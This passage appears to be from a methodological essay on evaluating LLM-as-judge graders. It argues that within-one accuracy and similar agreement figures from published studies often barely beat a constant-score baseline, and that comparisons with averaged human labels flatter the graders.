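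Corsi and colleagues also report how often a model put an assignment in the same degree class as the human marker. Most classes are ten marks wide, but this isn't a tolerance of ten marks. A mark of 60 and a mark of 69 agree because both are upper second class, while 69 and 70 disagree because 70 is a first. A constant gets credit here too:

| University | Share of human marks in the 60s | Models' agreement on degree class |
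|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 53% | 55% to 62% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 36% | 34% to 37% |

At Manchester Metropolitan, giving every assignment an upper second would have matched the human class about as often as the models did. The models' marks still carried some information about the assignments, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.43 with the human marks. Squared error gives a similar result at Nottingham, where always giving the mean human mark would produce a root mean squared error of 7.0, the standard deviation of the human marks. Two of the three models had an error of 7.6, and the third had 6.7.

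A band can also vary from item to item. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested language models on 1,545 essays from Estonian trial exams. Two people had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine aspects, giving a total out of 27. For a machine score M and human scores H₁ and H₂ on one aspect, Karjus and colleagues calculate how far the machine falls outside the human range:

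max(0, min(H₁, H₂) − M, M − max(H₁, H₂))

The error is zero if the machine's score M lies between the two human scores, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. The band is therefore wide where the two people disagreed and has no width where they agreed. That seems sensible, since a grader shouldn't lose credit for agreeing with one person over the other when they really disagree. But it also makes the essays that people found hardest to score the easiest for a machine to get right.

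Karjus and colleagues calculate the range for the total score by adding up the lower human score on each aspect to get the bottom and the higher one to get the top. This range can be much wider than the gap between the two people's totals. If one person gives an essay 3 and 1 on two aspects and the other gives it 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6.

The models' totals fell inside the range for 46% to 68% of the ninth-grade essays and 36% to 55% of the twelfth-grade ones. Shares were lowest for models with large offsets, such as GPT-4.1, which scored the twelfth-grade essays 4.68 points too high on average. These shares can't be compared with a human share, because the range includes both human raters' totals by construction. Karjus and colleagues also report each model's MAE and make a more useful comparison, between the model's errors on each aspect and the typical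 distance of one human score from the average of the two.

### The case for a band

Some tolerance bands are used to decide whether two marks are close enough to average, not to measure skill. In Estonia's regular upper secondary exam, two experts mark each essay, and its grade is the mean of their scores unless they differ by more than 30%. In that case a third expert reads the essay, as happened with 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. A band used this way works whether or not the essays differ much in quality.

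Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) defend the band as a measure of agreement in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*. Experienced English teachers and three language models scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students, using nine criteria and a scale from 1 to 10. Both the teachers and the models gave scores close to their own averages. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can be misleading with such uneven distributions, so the researchers also report within-one accuracy.

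The other argument for a tolerance band is that people can't reproduce their own scores exactly. One assessor accidentally scored the same essay twice, four days apart, and gave identical scores on five criteria and scores one point apart on the other four. Another wrote "Decent number of citations" about three essays and gave them a 6, a 7 and an 8. Expecting a grader to match such scores exactly would be unreasonable.

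Both observations are sound, but the clustering that makes QWK hard to interpret also makes a constant prediction more likely to fall within the tolerance band. The published means and standard deviations are enough to check this for F, one of the three main assessors. F's mean scores on the nine criteria lie between 6.6 and 7.3, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0. If the scores are whole numbers, any score more than a point from 7 is at least two points away, and the standard deviations are too small for many scores to be that far off. A model that always predicts 7 would therefore be within a point of F's score at least 78% of the time, averaged over the criteria, or about 93% if F's scores are roughly bell-shaped.

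Wang, Makarova and colleagues also report each model's within-one agreement with the human assessor it matched best. These figures range from 59% to 88%, and the researchers took them as evidence that models can give "sensible or reasonably good scores". On F's scores, the weakest model clearly did worse than a constant score would have, and the strongest may have too. Strictness was part of the reason, since a strict model could have ranked the essays well and still fallen outside the band. When GPT-4o scored all nine criteria at once, for example, it gave an average of 5.5 for the use of connecting words, while F's average was 7.2.

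The repeated scores support a tolerance of about one point on this scale, though this evidence is weak because only one essay was scored twice. But F's scores for different essays seldom differ by much more than one point, so a band wide enough to allow for an assessor's inconsistency also covers most of the differences between essays. Narrowing the band would penalise graders for noise in the labels, so it would be better to add essays that differ more, or to collect more ratings per essay.

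### Bands set from measured rater error

Engineers who build models to predict how people rate the quality of speech or video have a more systematic way to set a tolerance. Their human label is the mean opinion score, the average of many people's ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), known as P.1401, is a standard from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It covers several ways to compare predictions with these scores.

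One measure that uses a tolerance band is the outlier ratio. In *Perceived Audiovisual Quality Modelling* (2018), a prediction is an outlier if its error is larger than the 95% confidence interval of the human score. The tolerance therefore depends on how precisely people's ratings estimate the average. Another measure is the epsilon-insensitive root mean squared error, which ignores the part of each error within the confidence interval and squares only the excess. Unlike a hit rate, it penalises a prediction three points outside the interval more than one just beyond it.

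Pinson explains in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* why engineers wanted such a measure. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a model is inaccurate, because it can also occur when human scores cover only a narrow part of the scale. Wang, Makarova and colleagues had a similar worry about QWK but chose a fixed one-point band rather than one based on rater error. P.1401 also covers fixed bands, in a section on comparing how often models' errors stay below a preset threshold.

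How strict a measured band is depends heavily on the number of raters. Pinson gives the recommended minimum as 24 people for tests of internet video and 15 for broadcast television, while speech tests often have only 6 or 8 listeners per recording. Suppose that individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.8. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval then gives these tolerances:

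| Raters per item | Tolerance on each side of the mean |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.34 points |
| 15 | 0.44 points |
| 6 | 0.84 points |
| 3 | 1.99 points |

With 24 raters, the band is about a third as wide as the usual one-point tolerance. If the mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the normal-curve example, a constant prediction would fall within the band only 37% of the time, and a calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.6 would do so 45% of the time. With three raters, which is typical for sets of chatbot replies and summaries, the band is twice as wide as the usual one, so a constant prediction of 3 on a five-point scale would almost always count as correct.

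A ceiling effect makes an item's tolerance band too narrow. If all three raters give a reply a 5, their ratings have no spread, so the interval has no width and a prediction of 4.9 counts as an outlier. An average tolerance for the whole set avoids bands that are too narrow or too wide. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) describes one such threshold, the average confidence interval of the items used to train a model, but notes that these intervals aren't always available.

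*Beyond Correlation* proposes a constrained concordance index, which uses rater error in another way. It keeps only pairs of items whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and counts how often the model puts a pair in the same order as people did. Like a tolerance band, it avoids penalising a model for differences that the ratings can't establish. But a model that gives every item the same score gets no credit, because it never puts a pair in the right order.

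A model can also predict its own tolerance for each item. *ConformalMOS* (2026) does this for speech, predicting an interval that should contain the mean opinion score. Coverage, the share of scores that fall inside their intervals, is a hit rate like within-one accuracy, and wide enough intervals will always make it high. *ConformalMOS* therefore reports the average interval width alongside coverage. An interval from 1 to 5 would cover every possible score, but its width of four points would show that it gives no information about the recording.

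## Published graders set beside a constant score

Deng and colleagues ran 29 grader configurations on their 1,200 published figures and also reported results for a constant score of 8.13 out of 10, the mean human label. The constant is within one point of the human label on 87.9% of the figures, with a mean absolute error of 0.565. The best configuration reaches 93.4% and 0.418.

The configurations come from twelve vision-language models, run in up to three ways. The simplest is a single call that takes the figure, its caption and the text that cites it, and returns every score. The second adds the output of text-recognition software and some basic image measurements to the input. The third is a staged method with three calls: one for the image, one for the text alone, and one to compare the two resulting reports. A fixed program then applies the rubric's rules. The table shows the constant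 and five of the configurations. Rank correlation is 1 when a grader puts the figures in the same order as people do, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Predictor | Within one point | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, staged | 93.4% | 0.418 | 0.598 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8, single call | 92.4% | 0.443 | 0.582 |
| Qwen-VL-Max, single call | 88.8% | 0.520 | 0.416 |
| Constant of 8.13 | 87.9% | 0.565 | undefined |
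| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, single call with extra features | 84.6% | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| GLM-4.6V, single call | 81.0% | 0.662 | 0.438 |

The best grader's lead of 5.5 points is close to what the normal-curve formula gives. If a constant scores 87.9%, the formula gives about 94.7% for a calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.6. The constant misses about 145 of the 1,200 and the best grader about 79. The three methods' best results are within one point of each other (92.4%, 92.6% and 93.4%), and Deng and colleagues conclude that within-one accuracy barely separates the methods.

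Six of the 29 configurations score below the constant on within-one accuracy, and five of those six also have a higher MAE. Another seven beat it by less than two points on within-one accuracy. Some of those leads might disappear against a better constant, because the constant used here is the mean, which is only guaranteed to be the best choice for squared error.

Within-one accuracy and rank correlation also order the graders differently. With the extra features, Doubao has the third-highest rank correlation of all 29 configurations, yet its within-one accuracy is lower than the constant's. Qwen-VL-Max's single-call version has the lowest rank correlation but higher within-one accuracy than the constant. Anyone choosing between these two by within-one accuracy would pick the one that orders the figures worse.

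Doubao's offset of about −0.1 points is too small to explain the result, although Deng and colleagues describe the grader as harsh. Its scores may instead be too spread out. At a correlation of 0.58, a grader has a larger squared error than the constant once its scores are about 1.2 times as spread out as the labels. A spread that wide would fit the results, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

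### Layout and captions

The overall label is an average of up to five qualities, and a constant score does much better on some of them than on others. The constant used below is each quality's mean. Deng and colleagues report the graders' errors for only three of the five qualities in their main results.

| Quality | Constant | Constant within one point | Constant's MAE | Lowest MAE of any grader |
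|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and layout | 8.61 | 95.4% | 0.404 | – |
| Visual clarity | 8.31 | 83.3% | 0.572 | – |
| Low risk of misleading readers | 8.04 | 79.4% | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| Consistency with the citing text | 8.27 | 60.2% | 0.989 | 0.833 |
| Consistency with the caption | 7.48 | 53.2% | 1.092 | 0.862 |
| Overall | 8.13 | 87.9% | 0.565 | 0.418 |

On layout, even a perfect grader could beat the constant score by only 4.6 points. The possible improvement is much larger on captions. Published figures usually look tidy, but their captions often omit what a panel or axis shows, and a rater who thinks a caption leaves out a key metric can give it 6 at most. All 29 configurations had a lower MAE than the constant on captions, but six had a higher MAE than the constant on consistency with the citing text.

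Averaging the five qualities brings the labels closer together, so the constant does better on the overall score than on four of the five. A developer who reported only the overall score would be testing the grader where reading the figure matters less than it does for most of the individual qualities.

The constant score also falls within one point of the overall label more often than two raters fall within one point of each other (71.5%). An average of several ratings is easier to match than one rater's score, so this doesn't make the constant a better judge than a person.

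Deng and colleagues also compared their staged method with ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, on 120 figures. The staged method cut the MAE from 1.493 to 0.746 with GPT-5.6-Sol and from 1.461 to 0.873 with a newer Doubao model. These are large improvements, but they don't show that the staged method beats a constant score, since all four errors are higher than the constant's 0.565 on the full set. The comparison with the constant is loose, because the labels of those 120 figures may vary more than the rest, and a constant might do worse on them too.

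### Chatbot replies and the most common level

Most of the graders tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) did worse than a constant score. The paper compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each one answered in two ways. "Choice" takes the most probable level, while "Score" averages the levels, weighted by probability, and rounds the result.

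One of their test sets has 90 replies from HelpSteer2, the set of chatbot responses with high coherence scores. Each reply is labeled for four attributes on a five-level scale, which gives 360 labels in all. A constant score set to each attribute's most common level matches 60.0% of the labels.

| Predictor | Exact accuracy | Mean QWK | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider Choice | 63.1% | 0.47 | +0.09 |
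| Constant for each attribute | 60.0% | 0 | – |
| Decider Score | 55.3% | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Gemini | 54.6% | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| Jev Choice | 48.6% | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 46.8% | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Jev Score | 44.4% | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Luna | 39.2% | 0.29 | −0.48 |

The constant score has a slight advantage because Rao and Callison-Burch chose its levels from the same 360 labels. That can't explain its lead of 11 to 21 points over Luna, DeepSeek and both versions of Jev, which are all significantly worse. Gemini trails by about five points, which could be chance (p = 0.075).

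These judges still distinguish between replies to some extent. The three language models and Jev Choice average about 0.31 on QWK, where a constant score gets zero because it never varies with the labels. They all also give lower scores than people did, so they miss some exact matches even when they rank the replies sensibly.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that Luna, Jev Choice and Gemini are all less accurate than a constant score. Comparing the judges only with each other would therefore be misleading. Jev Choice is significantly more accurate than Luna, by 10.2 points, and Gemini is significantly more accurate than Jev Choice, by 5.7 points.

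Decider Choice is the only grader that scored higher than the constant, and its developers trained it partly on HelpSteer2's attribute labels. Even if the training data didn't include these 90 replies, the model had learned from those labels how HelpSteer2's annotators use the scale. Its lead is still so small that chance could easily produce it (p = 0.37). Of the 81 labels that only one of the two got right, Decider Choice got 45 and the constant got 36.

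Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. The judges' instructions define "correctness" as including all the relevant facts and making no errors. But the human correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with the labels for overall helpfulness, which suggests that annotators were mostly recording how good they found the reply. A judge that followed these instructions and checked the facts strictly could therefore match the human labels less accurately.

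### Knowing only who wrote the answer

A constant score is one kind of no-read baseline, a predictor that ignores the content it is supposed to grade. Rao and Callison-Burch used another kind for LFQA, a set of answers to questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit users wrote some and ChatGPT wrote others. Three crowd workers rated each answer's amount of information, formality and factuality on scales of three or four levels.

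On a sample of 120 answers, always choosing the most common level for each quality is right 61.1% of the time. A rule that also uses whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer is right 68.1% of the time. The seven graders are right between 65.0% and 71.7% of the time, and none differs significantly from the second rule.

The rule scores highest on amount of information (74.2%) and formality (73.3%), where one would expect ChatGPT and Reddit users to differ most. It scores only 56.7% on factuality. A grader could therefore do well on this set by recognising ChatGPT's style, even if it couldn't tell a good ChatGPT answer from a bad one.

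The graders probably do more than that. Their mean QWK is between 0.42 and 0.51, compared with 0.28 for the rule, though Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether this difference is significant. All seven graders beat the constant's 61.1%, so comparing them only with a constant would have made them look better. When a set mixes sources of different quality, the source is worth testing as a baseline too.

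### Essays scored one level too low

Rao and Callison-Burch's largest set with graded levels is a sample of 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by school students learning English. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and cohesion. The human label is the average of the two scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up.

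| Grader | Exact accuracy | Within one level | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider Score | 51.0% | 98.0% | −0.40 |
| Decider Choice | 47.1% | 97.3% | −0.46 |
| Gemini | 29.8% | 90.5% | −0.77 |
| Jev Score | 15.3% | 70.1% | −1.15 |
| DeepSeek | 15.0% | 65.3% | −1.16 |
| Luna | 14.1% | 61.7% | −1.28 |
| Jev Choice | 13.4% | 64.3% | −1.25 |

The main results don't include a constant score for these essays, but the published figures are enough to calculate a minimum for its accuracy. Of the 1,548 labels, 36.3% are 4s or 5s, only one is a 1, and the other 63.6% are 2s or 3s. Either the 2s or the 3s must make up at least half of that 63.6%, so the best constant score exactly matches at least 31.8% of the labels, more than five of the seven graders do.

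A constant score of 3 is within one level of the label at least 88% of the time. It misses only the labels at 1 and 5, and Gemini's results limit how many 5s there can be. If the label is 5, Gemini either gave a 4 or a 5 or missed by more than one level. It gave a 4 or a 5 on 2.1% of the labels and missed by more than one level on 9.5%, so at most 11.7% of the labels can be 5s, allowing for rounding. Luna, DeepSeek and both versions of Jev are at least 18 points below the 88% minimum. Whether Gemini and the Decider beat the constant depends on the actual number of 5s.

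Most of these errors are scores that are too low, including 99.5% of Jev Choice's errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score, Jev Choice's exact accuracy rose from 13.4% to 50.4%, compared with 51.4% agreement between the two human raters. The same shift also improved Jev Score and the three language models, and the five graders' accuracy then ranged from 46.8% for Luna to 59.6% for Gemini. The Decider's accuracy fell in both versions.

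The shift doesn't change how a grader orders the essays, apart from ties at the top of the scale. Before the shift, Jev Choice scored nearly all the essays too low but ordered them reasonably well. Its rank correlation with the mean human score, averaged over the six traits, was 0.481, about the same as the correlation between the two raters (0.483).

Rao and Callison-Burch chose the one-level shift using the same labels they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on a new set. The shifted graders also may not beat a constant score. If nearly all of the 2s and 3s were 3s, a constant score of 3 would have an exact accuracy of almost 64%.

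The rounding rule accounts for part of the offset. For nearly half of the labels, the average of the two scores falls halfway between levels, and rounding all of these up raises the average label by 0.23 levels. Rounding them down instead would raise Jev Choice's exact accuracy to 29.1% and bring Decider Choice's offset to almost zero.

The rest may come from what the raters knew. The rubric gives a 3 for grammar if an essay has "some errors", and the raters had trained on essays by English learners. The graders had only the written levels and a note that 5 means "native-like facility". A typical learner's essay seems worse when measured against native writers. Rao and Callison-Burch offer this explanation tentatively, partly because the Decider read the same text and came close to the raters.

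### When a correction imitates a constant

Shifting a grader's scores by one level can also raise its accuracy by making it behave more like a constant score. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets, researchers rated how engaging 60 replies were on a three-level scale. The replies come from conversations in which the speakers take on personas, and 63.3% of the labels are at the top level.

The language models and both versions of Jev matched 16.9% to 26.7% of the labels before their scores were shifted up one level, and 69.5% to 80.0% afterward. The shift turns every 2 into a 3 and leaves every 3 unchanged, so most of the shifted scores are probably 3s. Always giving a 3 would match 63.3% of the labels. Jev Choice gained more than 50 percentage points from the shift but ended up only six points above that constant score.

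Within-one accuracy is uninformative on a three-level scale, because a constant score of 2 always gets 100%. Four of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets use such a scale. Two contain ratings of single replies and whole dialogues, and two contain replies rated for qualities such as how engaging they are. The seven graders score between 85.9% and 99.5% on these sets, and even the human raters, measured against one another, score between 95.5% and 98.0%.

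### Predicting baseball fans' ratings

Some studies report a high within-one figure without comparing it to that of a constant score, but publish enough data to make the comparison. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict how baseball fans had rated a day at the game. Fans of five Major League teams scored their experience from 0 to 10, then explained the score in writing. The model saw only the explanation. Each human label is one fan's own score, not an average of several raters.

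Hong and colleagues, who work at the company Dimension Labs, report that two-thirds of the predictions fell within one point of the fan's score and call this a strong baseline. The ratings have a clear ceiling effect. An appendix gives the number of fans at each score:

| Score | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1,203 | 603 | 540 | 1,144 | 1,751 | 1,547 | 3,187 |

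Of these 9,975 fans, 6,485 gave an 8, 9 or 10. A constant prediction of 9 would therefore be within one point of the fan's score 65.0% of the time. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the constant score that does best on each measure.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Best constant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 36% | 31.9% (always 10) |
| Within-one accuracy | 67% | 65.0% (always 9) |
| MAE | 1.29 | 1.91 (always 8) |

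Reading the fans' responses raises within-one accuracy by about two points over a constant score. GPT-4.1's within-one accuracy is 67% both in the main results and on the 9,975 fans in the appendix, although the main results cover slightly more responses.

The model and the constant differ more within each group of fans than the two-point lead suggests. Among fans who gave 8 or more, the constant is always within a point of the fan's score, and GPT-4.1 is within a point about 76% of the time. Among the 3,490 who gave 7 or less, GPT-4.1 is within a point about half the time and the constant never is, so the constant cannot help a team find its unhappy fans.

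Other measures show GPT-4.1's skill much more clearly. Its MAE is about a third lower than the best constant's, and its rank correlation with the fans' scores is 0.86, far higher than that of any grader in Deng and colleagues' study. This is the reverse of the pattern on layout in scientific figures, where almost any score near the average would be close enough. Fans' scores vary a great deal and GPT-4.1 follows them well, but the one-point band barely reflects this.

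GPT-4.1's main fault is an offset of −0.96. It predicted a 5 for a fan who gave a 10 and wrote that everything was great except for a $40 parking charge. Hong and colleagues argue that such gaps arise partly because fans score the whole day but write about whatever stood out, which is often a complaint. If so, some of the model's misses are not misreadings of the text, though they still count as misses if the goal is to predict the score.

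Hong and colleagues also had the model label its confidence in each prediction. Of the high-confidence predictions, 82% were within one point, compared with 47% of the medium-confidence ones. They recommend keeping only the high-confidence predictions when accuracy matters most. But the published counts don't separate the fans' scores by confidence. Fans who write "11/10 amazing experience" are easy to predict and also give 10s, so a constant score of 9 might also be more accurate for the high-confidence group. We can't tell from those counts how much of the rise to 82% comes from better reading and how much from an easier mix of fans.

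### Forecasts and the reasons given for them

A constant answer also scores well when most of the possible answers are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast real events. Its data cover 1,367 events, split into 72,136 yes-or-no questions, or about 53 per event. One event might be the winner of the NBA championship, with a separate question for each team. Only one of the 30 teams can win, so always answering "no" would be right on 29 of the 30 questions.

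Yang and colleagues ask models for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and compare them with a baseline from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a "yes" contract costs 80 cents and a "no" contract costs 20, the baseline forecast is 80%. This baseline is harder to beat than a constant because traders follow the news.

The models also write a short rationale for each forecast. The outcome doesn't show whether a rationale was well argued, because a forecast can be right or wrong however carefully it was made. Anyone who uses a judge to score the rationales therefore needs human ratings to check it against, and again has to interpret the judge's agreement with those ratings without a constant score for comparison.

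Suppose a judge scores rationales from 1 to 5 and comes within one point of the human rating on 94% of them. If people gave a 1 or a 2 to no more than 6% of the rationales, a constant score of 4 would do at least as well. If their ratings were spread evenly across the scale, the best constant score would reach only 60%, and the judge's 94% would be strong evidence of skill.

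## Averaged labels and the comparison with human raters

Researchers who don't compare a grader with a constant usually compare it with human raters. They conclude that the grader can stand in for a rater if it agrees with the human label about as well as the raters agree with one another. Huang and colleagues make this argument for their judge of scientific formulas, which came within one level of the experts' combined label on 98.5% of the items. On each of three scores, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with that label was within the range for pairs of experts.

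But the judge has to match a label that combines five people's scores, which is easier than matching one other person, as each expert has to. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect by comparing the same language models' answers with three human coders individually and then with the coders' majority choice. The models' average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher against the majority, although their answers were the same in both comparisons.

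Huang and colleagues also report the judge's agreement with each expert separately, which ranges from 0.66 to 0.88, compared with 0.62 to 0.91 for pairs of experts. This is a fairer comparison, and it supports their conclusion.

Averages also vary less than single ratings, which is another reason the constant in Deng and colleagues' set comes within a point of the mean label more often than two raters come within a point of each other.

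### When a constant has a smaller error than a person

A fairer method is to hold out one rater and score both that rater and the grader against the mean of the remaining raters. Even then, a constant prediction, which gives every item the same score, can have a smaller error than the held-out rater.

Suppose each rating is an item's true quality plus random noise. Call the variance of true quality across items Q and the variance of the noise E. If there are m other raters, their mean is the true quality plus noise with variance E/m. The held-out rater misses this target because of that person's own noise and the noise left in the mean. A constant set at the average quality misses it because items differ in quality and, again, because of the noise left in the mean:

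Rater's mean squared error = E + E/m

Constant's mean squared error = Q + E/m

Both squared errors include the term E/m, so the size of the panel doesn't affect which is smaller. The constant has a smaller squared error than a human rater whenever Q is less than E. This is the same as single-rater reliability being below 0.5, since that reliability is Q/(Q + E), the share of the variance in one person's ratings that comes from real differences between items.

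For example, suppose one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and a total variance of 1. Against the mean of three other raters, the person's squared error is 0.80 and the constant's is 0.60. Against the mean of 79 other raters, these errors fall to 0.61 and 0.41.

The constant can have a lower error than the human figure even more easily when the two are measured against different targets. Two raters' scores have a mean squared difference of 2E, while the constant's error against the mean of a very large panel is close to Q. The constant's error is then lower at any reliability below two thirds.

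The result assumes that raters are equally noisy, that none is systematically strict or lenient, and that their errors are independent. If raters differ in strictness, those differences add to each rater's error, and the constant has the smaller error whenever Q is less than the sum of the noise and strictness variances. Differences in strictness don't affect the correlation between two raters, so it can be above 0.5 even when the constant has the smaller error.

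If some raters are noisier than others, each rater beats the constant only if their own noise variance is below Q. A careful expert might do so even if the average rater does not. Errors that raters share, perhaps because they saw one another's scores, look like true quality in the data and make the reliability seem higher than it is.

The 0.5 threshold also applies to MAE and within-one accuracy if the distribution of errors is roughly bell-shaped. It doesn't apply to correlation, because correlation with a constant is undefined.

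### The threshold in real ratings

Deng and colleagues report how much each rater's ratings of their scientific figures differed from the other raters', which allows a rough check. The check uses Krippendorff's alpha as an estimate of single-rater reliability.

| Quality | Alpha among raters | One rater's MAE | Constant's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and layout | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.404 |
| Visual clarity | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.572 |
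| Low risk of misleading readers | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.778 |
| Consistency with the caption | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.092 |
| Consistency with the citing text | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.989 |

The constant has a smaller error than the human rater on the four qualities where alpha is below 0.5, and a larger error on the fifth. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because it is scored against the mean of all the raters' ratings, while each rater is scored against the mean of the others' ratings. Under the model, this advantage lowers the constant's typical error by less than a tenth when there are three raters, which is too little to explain the gaps.

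A ceiling effect doesn't always mean low reliability. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates single-rater reliability for both panels that rated the 1,600 SummEval summaries. The experts' reliability is 0.90 on consistency, even though about 81% of the summaries have the top consistency label. On relevance it is only 0.45. The experts largely agreed about which summaries fell short on consistency, but some of that agreement may be shared error, because in the second round they could see one another's first-round scores.

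Reliability among SummEval's crowdworkers is between 0.48 and 0.50 on all four qualities, so a constant prediction should have a slightly smaller squared error than a typical crowdworker. But one crowdworker's scores correlate at about 0.62 with the mean of the other four crowdworkers' scores, so a crowdworker can still be much better than a constant at telling items apart.

Averaged labels matter for claims that a grader outperforms a human. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) scored the fluency of 130 English learners by combining measurements of speech timing with a language model's judgment. About 80 trained raters had scored each speech. The automatic scores have a rank correlation of 0.818 with the raters' mean, compared with 0.62 for a single rater.

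Single-rater reliability in that set is 0.37, so a constant prediction would have about 40% less squared error than a typical rater. Beating a rater on error would therefore have meant little. Uehara's result is stronger because it uses correlation, but a single rater is still easy to beat. At the reported reliability, the average of about four raters would match the automatic scores.

### Items on which raters disagree

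An overall comparison can also hide large differences between easy and disputed items. *Beyond Correlation* introduced the practice of splitting a set by how well its raters agree. One example is MNLI, in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A Claude 3 Sonnet judge looks about as good as a person there, because its agreement with the human majority (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) is close to the people's agreement with one another (0.70).

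However, on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the judge reached only 0.83, while the people reached 1.00. On the most disputed 16%, the judge reached 0.37 and the people only 0.04. The judge's lead on the disputed items had made up for its errors on the clear ones.

*Beyond Correlation* also simulated two human raters and a grader that picked labels at random. When the raters disagreed on a large share of the items, even the random grader could seem to agree with the human label better than they agreed with each other. If two raters disagree on an item, a third label matches one of them or neither, so it can't do worse than they did.

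He and colleagues added a held-out human to this method. They re-analysed three sets from software engineering: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, the 400 commit messages with six each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. For each set, they scored the original study's best judge against the median human rating. They also held out each rater in turn and scored that rater against the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for five of their nine comparisons.

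| Set and quality | Human raters with one another | Held-out human with the rest | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge agrees with the median more closely than people agree with one another, but less closely than a held-out person agrees with the rest. The judge scores below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, although the readability gap could be due to chance and the gap on why the code changed is small.

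On the half of the commit messages where scores for "why" differed by at least two points, GPT-4's lead over a held-out human could be chance. GPT-4 agreed with the median at 0.63, and the held-out human reached 0.57. The lead looked larger when GPT-4's result was compared with the human raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.40.

On the most disputed code summaries, the judge kept its lead even over a held-out human. He et al. attribute such leads to how the items were chosen. A summary counts as disputed because its raters' scores happened to differ, so those raters are bound to agree poorly on it. An outsider whose scores played no part in the selection isn't subject to this effect.

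To test this, they put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two raters decide which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo, tested the same way, led by 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore isn't evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

Newer judges didn't consistently improve on the older ones. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several model calls. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. The two combined methods did well on readability, where their agreement with the median was 0.52 and 0.46.

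### Human-Ceiling Agreement

He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It compares a judge with individual ratings, so it doesn't need a combined label. For each item i, it uses three average distances:

- Cᵢ is the distance between pairs of human ratings.
- Dᵢ is the distance between the judge's score and the human ratings.
- Rᵢ is the expected distance between a random score and the human ratings. The random scorer ignores the item and draws from all the human ratings in the set.

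Each item has a weight wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Cᵢ), so items count for more when people agree much better than random scores would. The formula is:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

A judge no closer to the ratings than a random draw gets 0, and one as close as another human rater gets 1.

He and colleagues don't report the HCA of a constant scorer, but the formula shows that the best one can't score below zero. The random scorer is a mixture of constant scorers. If 30% of the human ratings are 4s, it gives a 4 in 30% of cases, and likewise for the other levels. The constant scorers' HCA scores, weighted by how often each level occurs, must therefore average zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero.

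The example that He and colleagues use to explain the HCA formula shows how high a rule that always gives the same rating can score. Only two of the example's three items have any weight, one that people rated 5, 5, 5 and one that they rated 4, 4, 3. A judge that gives both items a 4 gets an HCA of 0.60, as would a rule that always gives a 4. A rule that always gives a 5 would get 0.90.

A constant score has less room to do well on larger sets. If each label in the invented set of 200 chatbot replies were the unanimous choice of a panel, the best constant, 4, would get an HCA of 0.17 and the strict judge would get 0.48. The constant had the higher within-one accuracy, at 93% against the judge's 87%. The judge gets the higher HCA because random scores fall far from the rare low ratings, which gives those items large weights, and the judge gets most of them nearly right.

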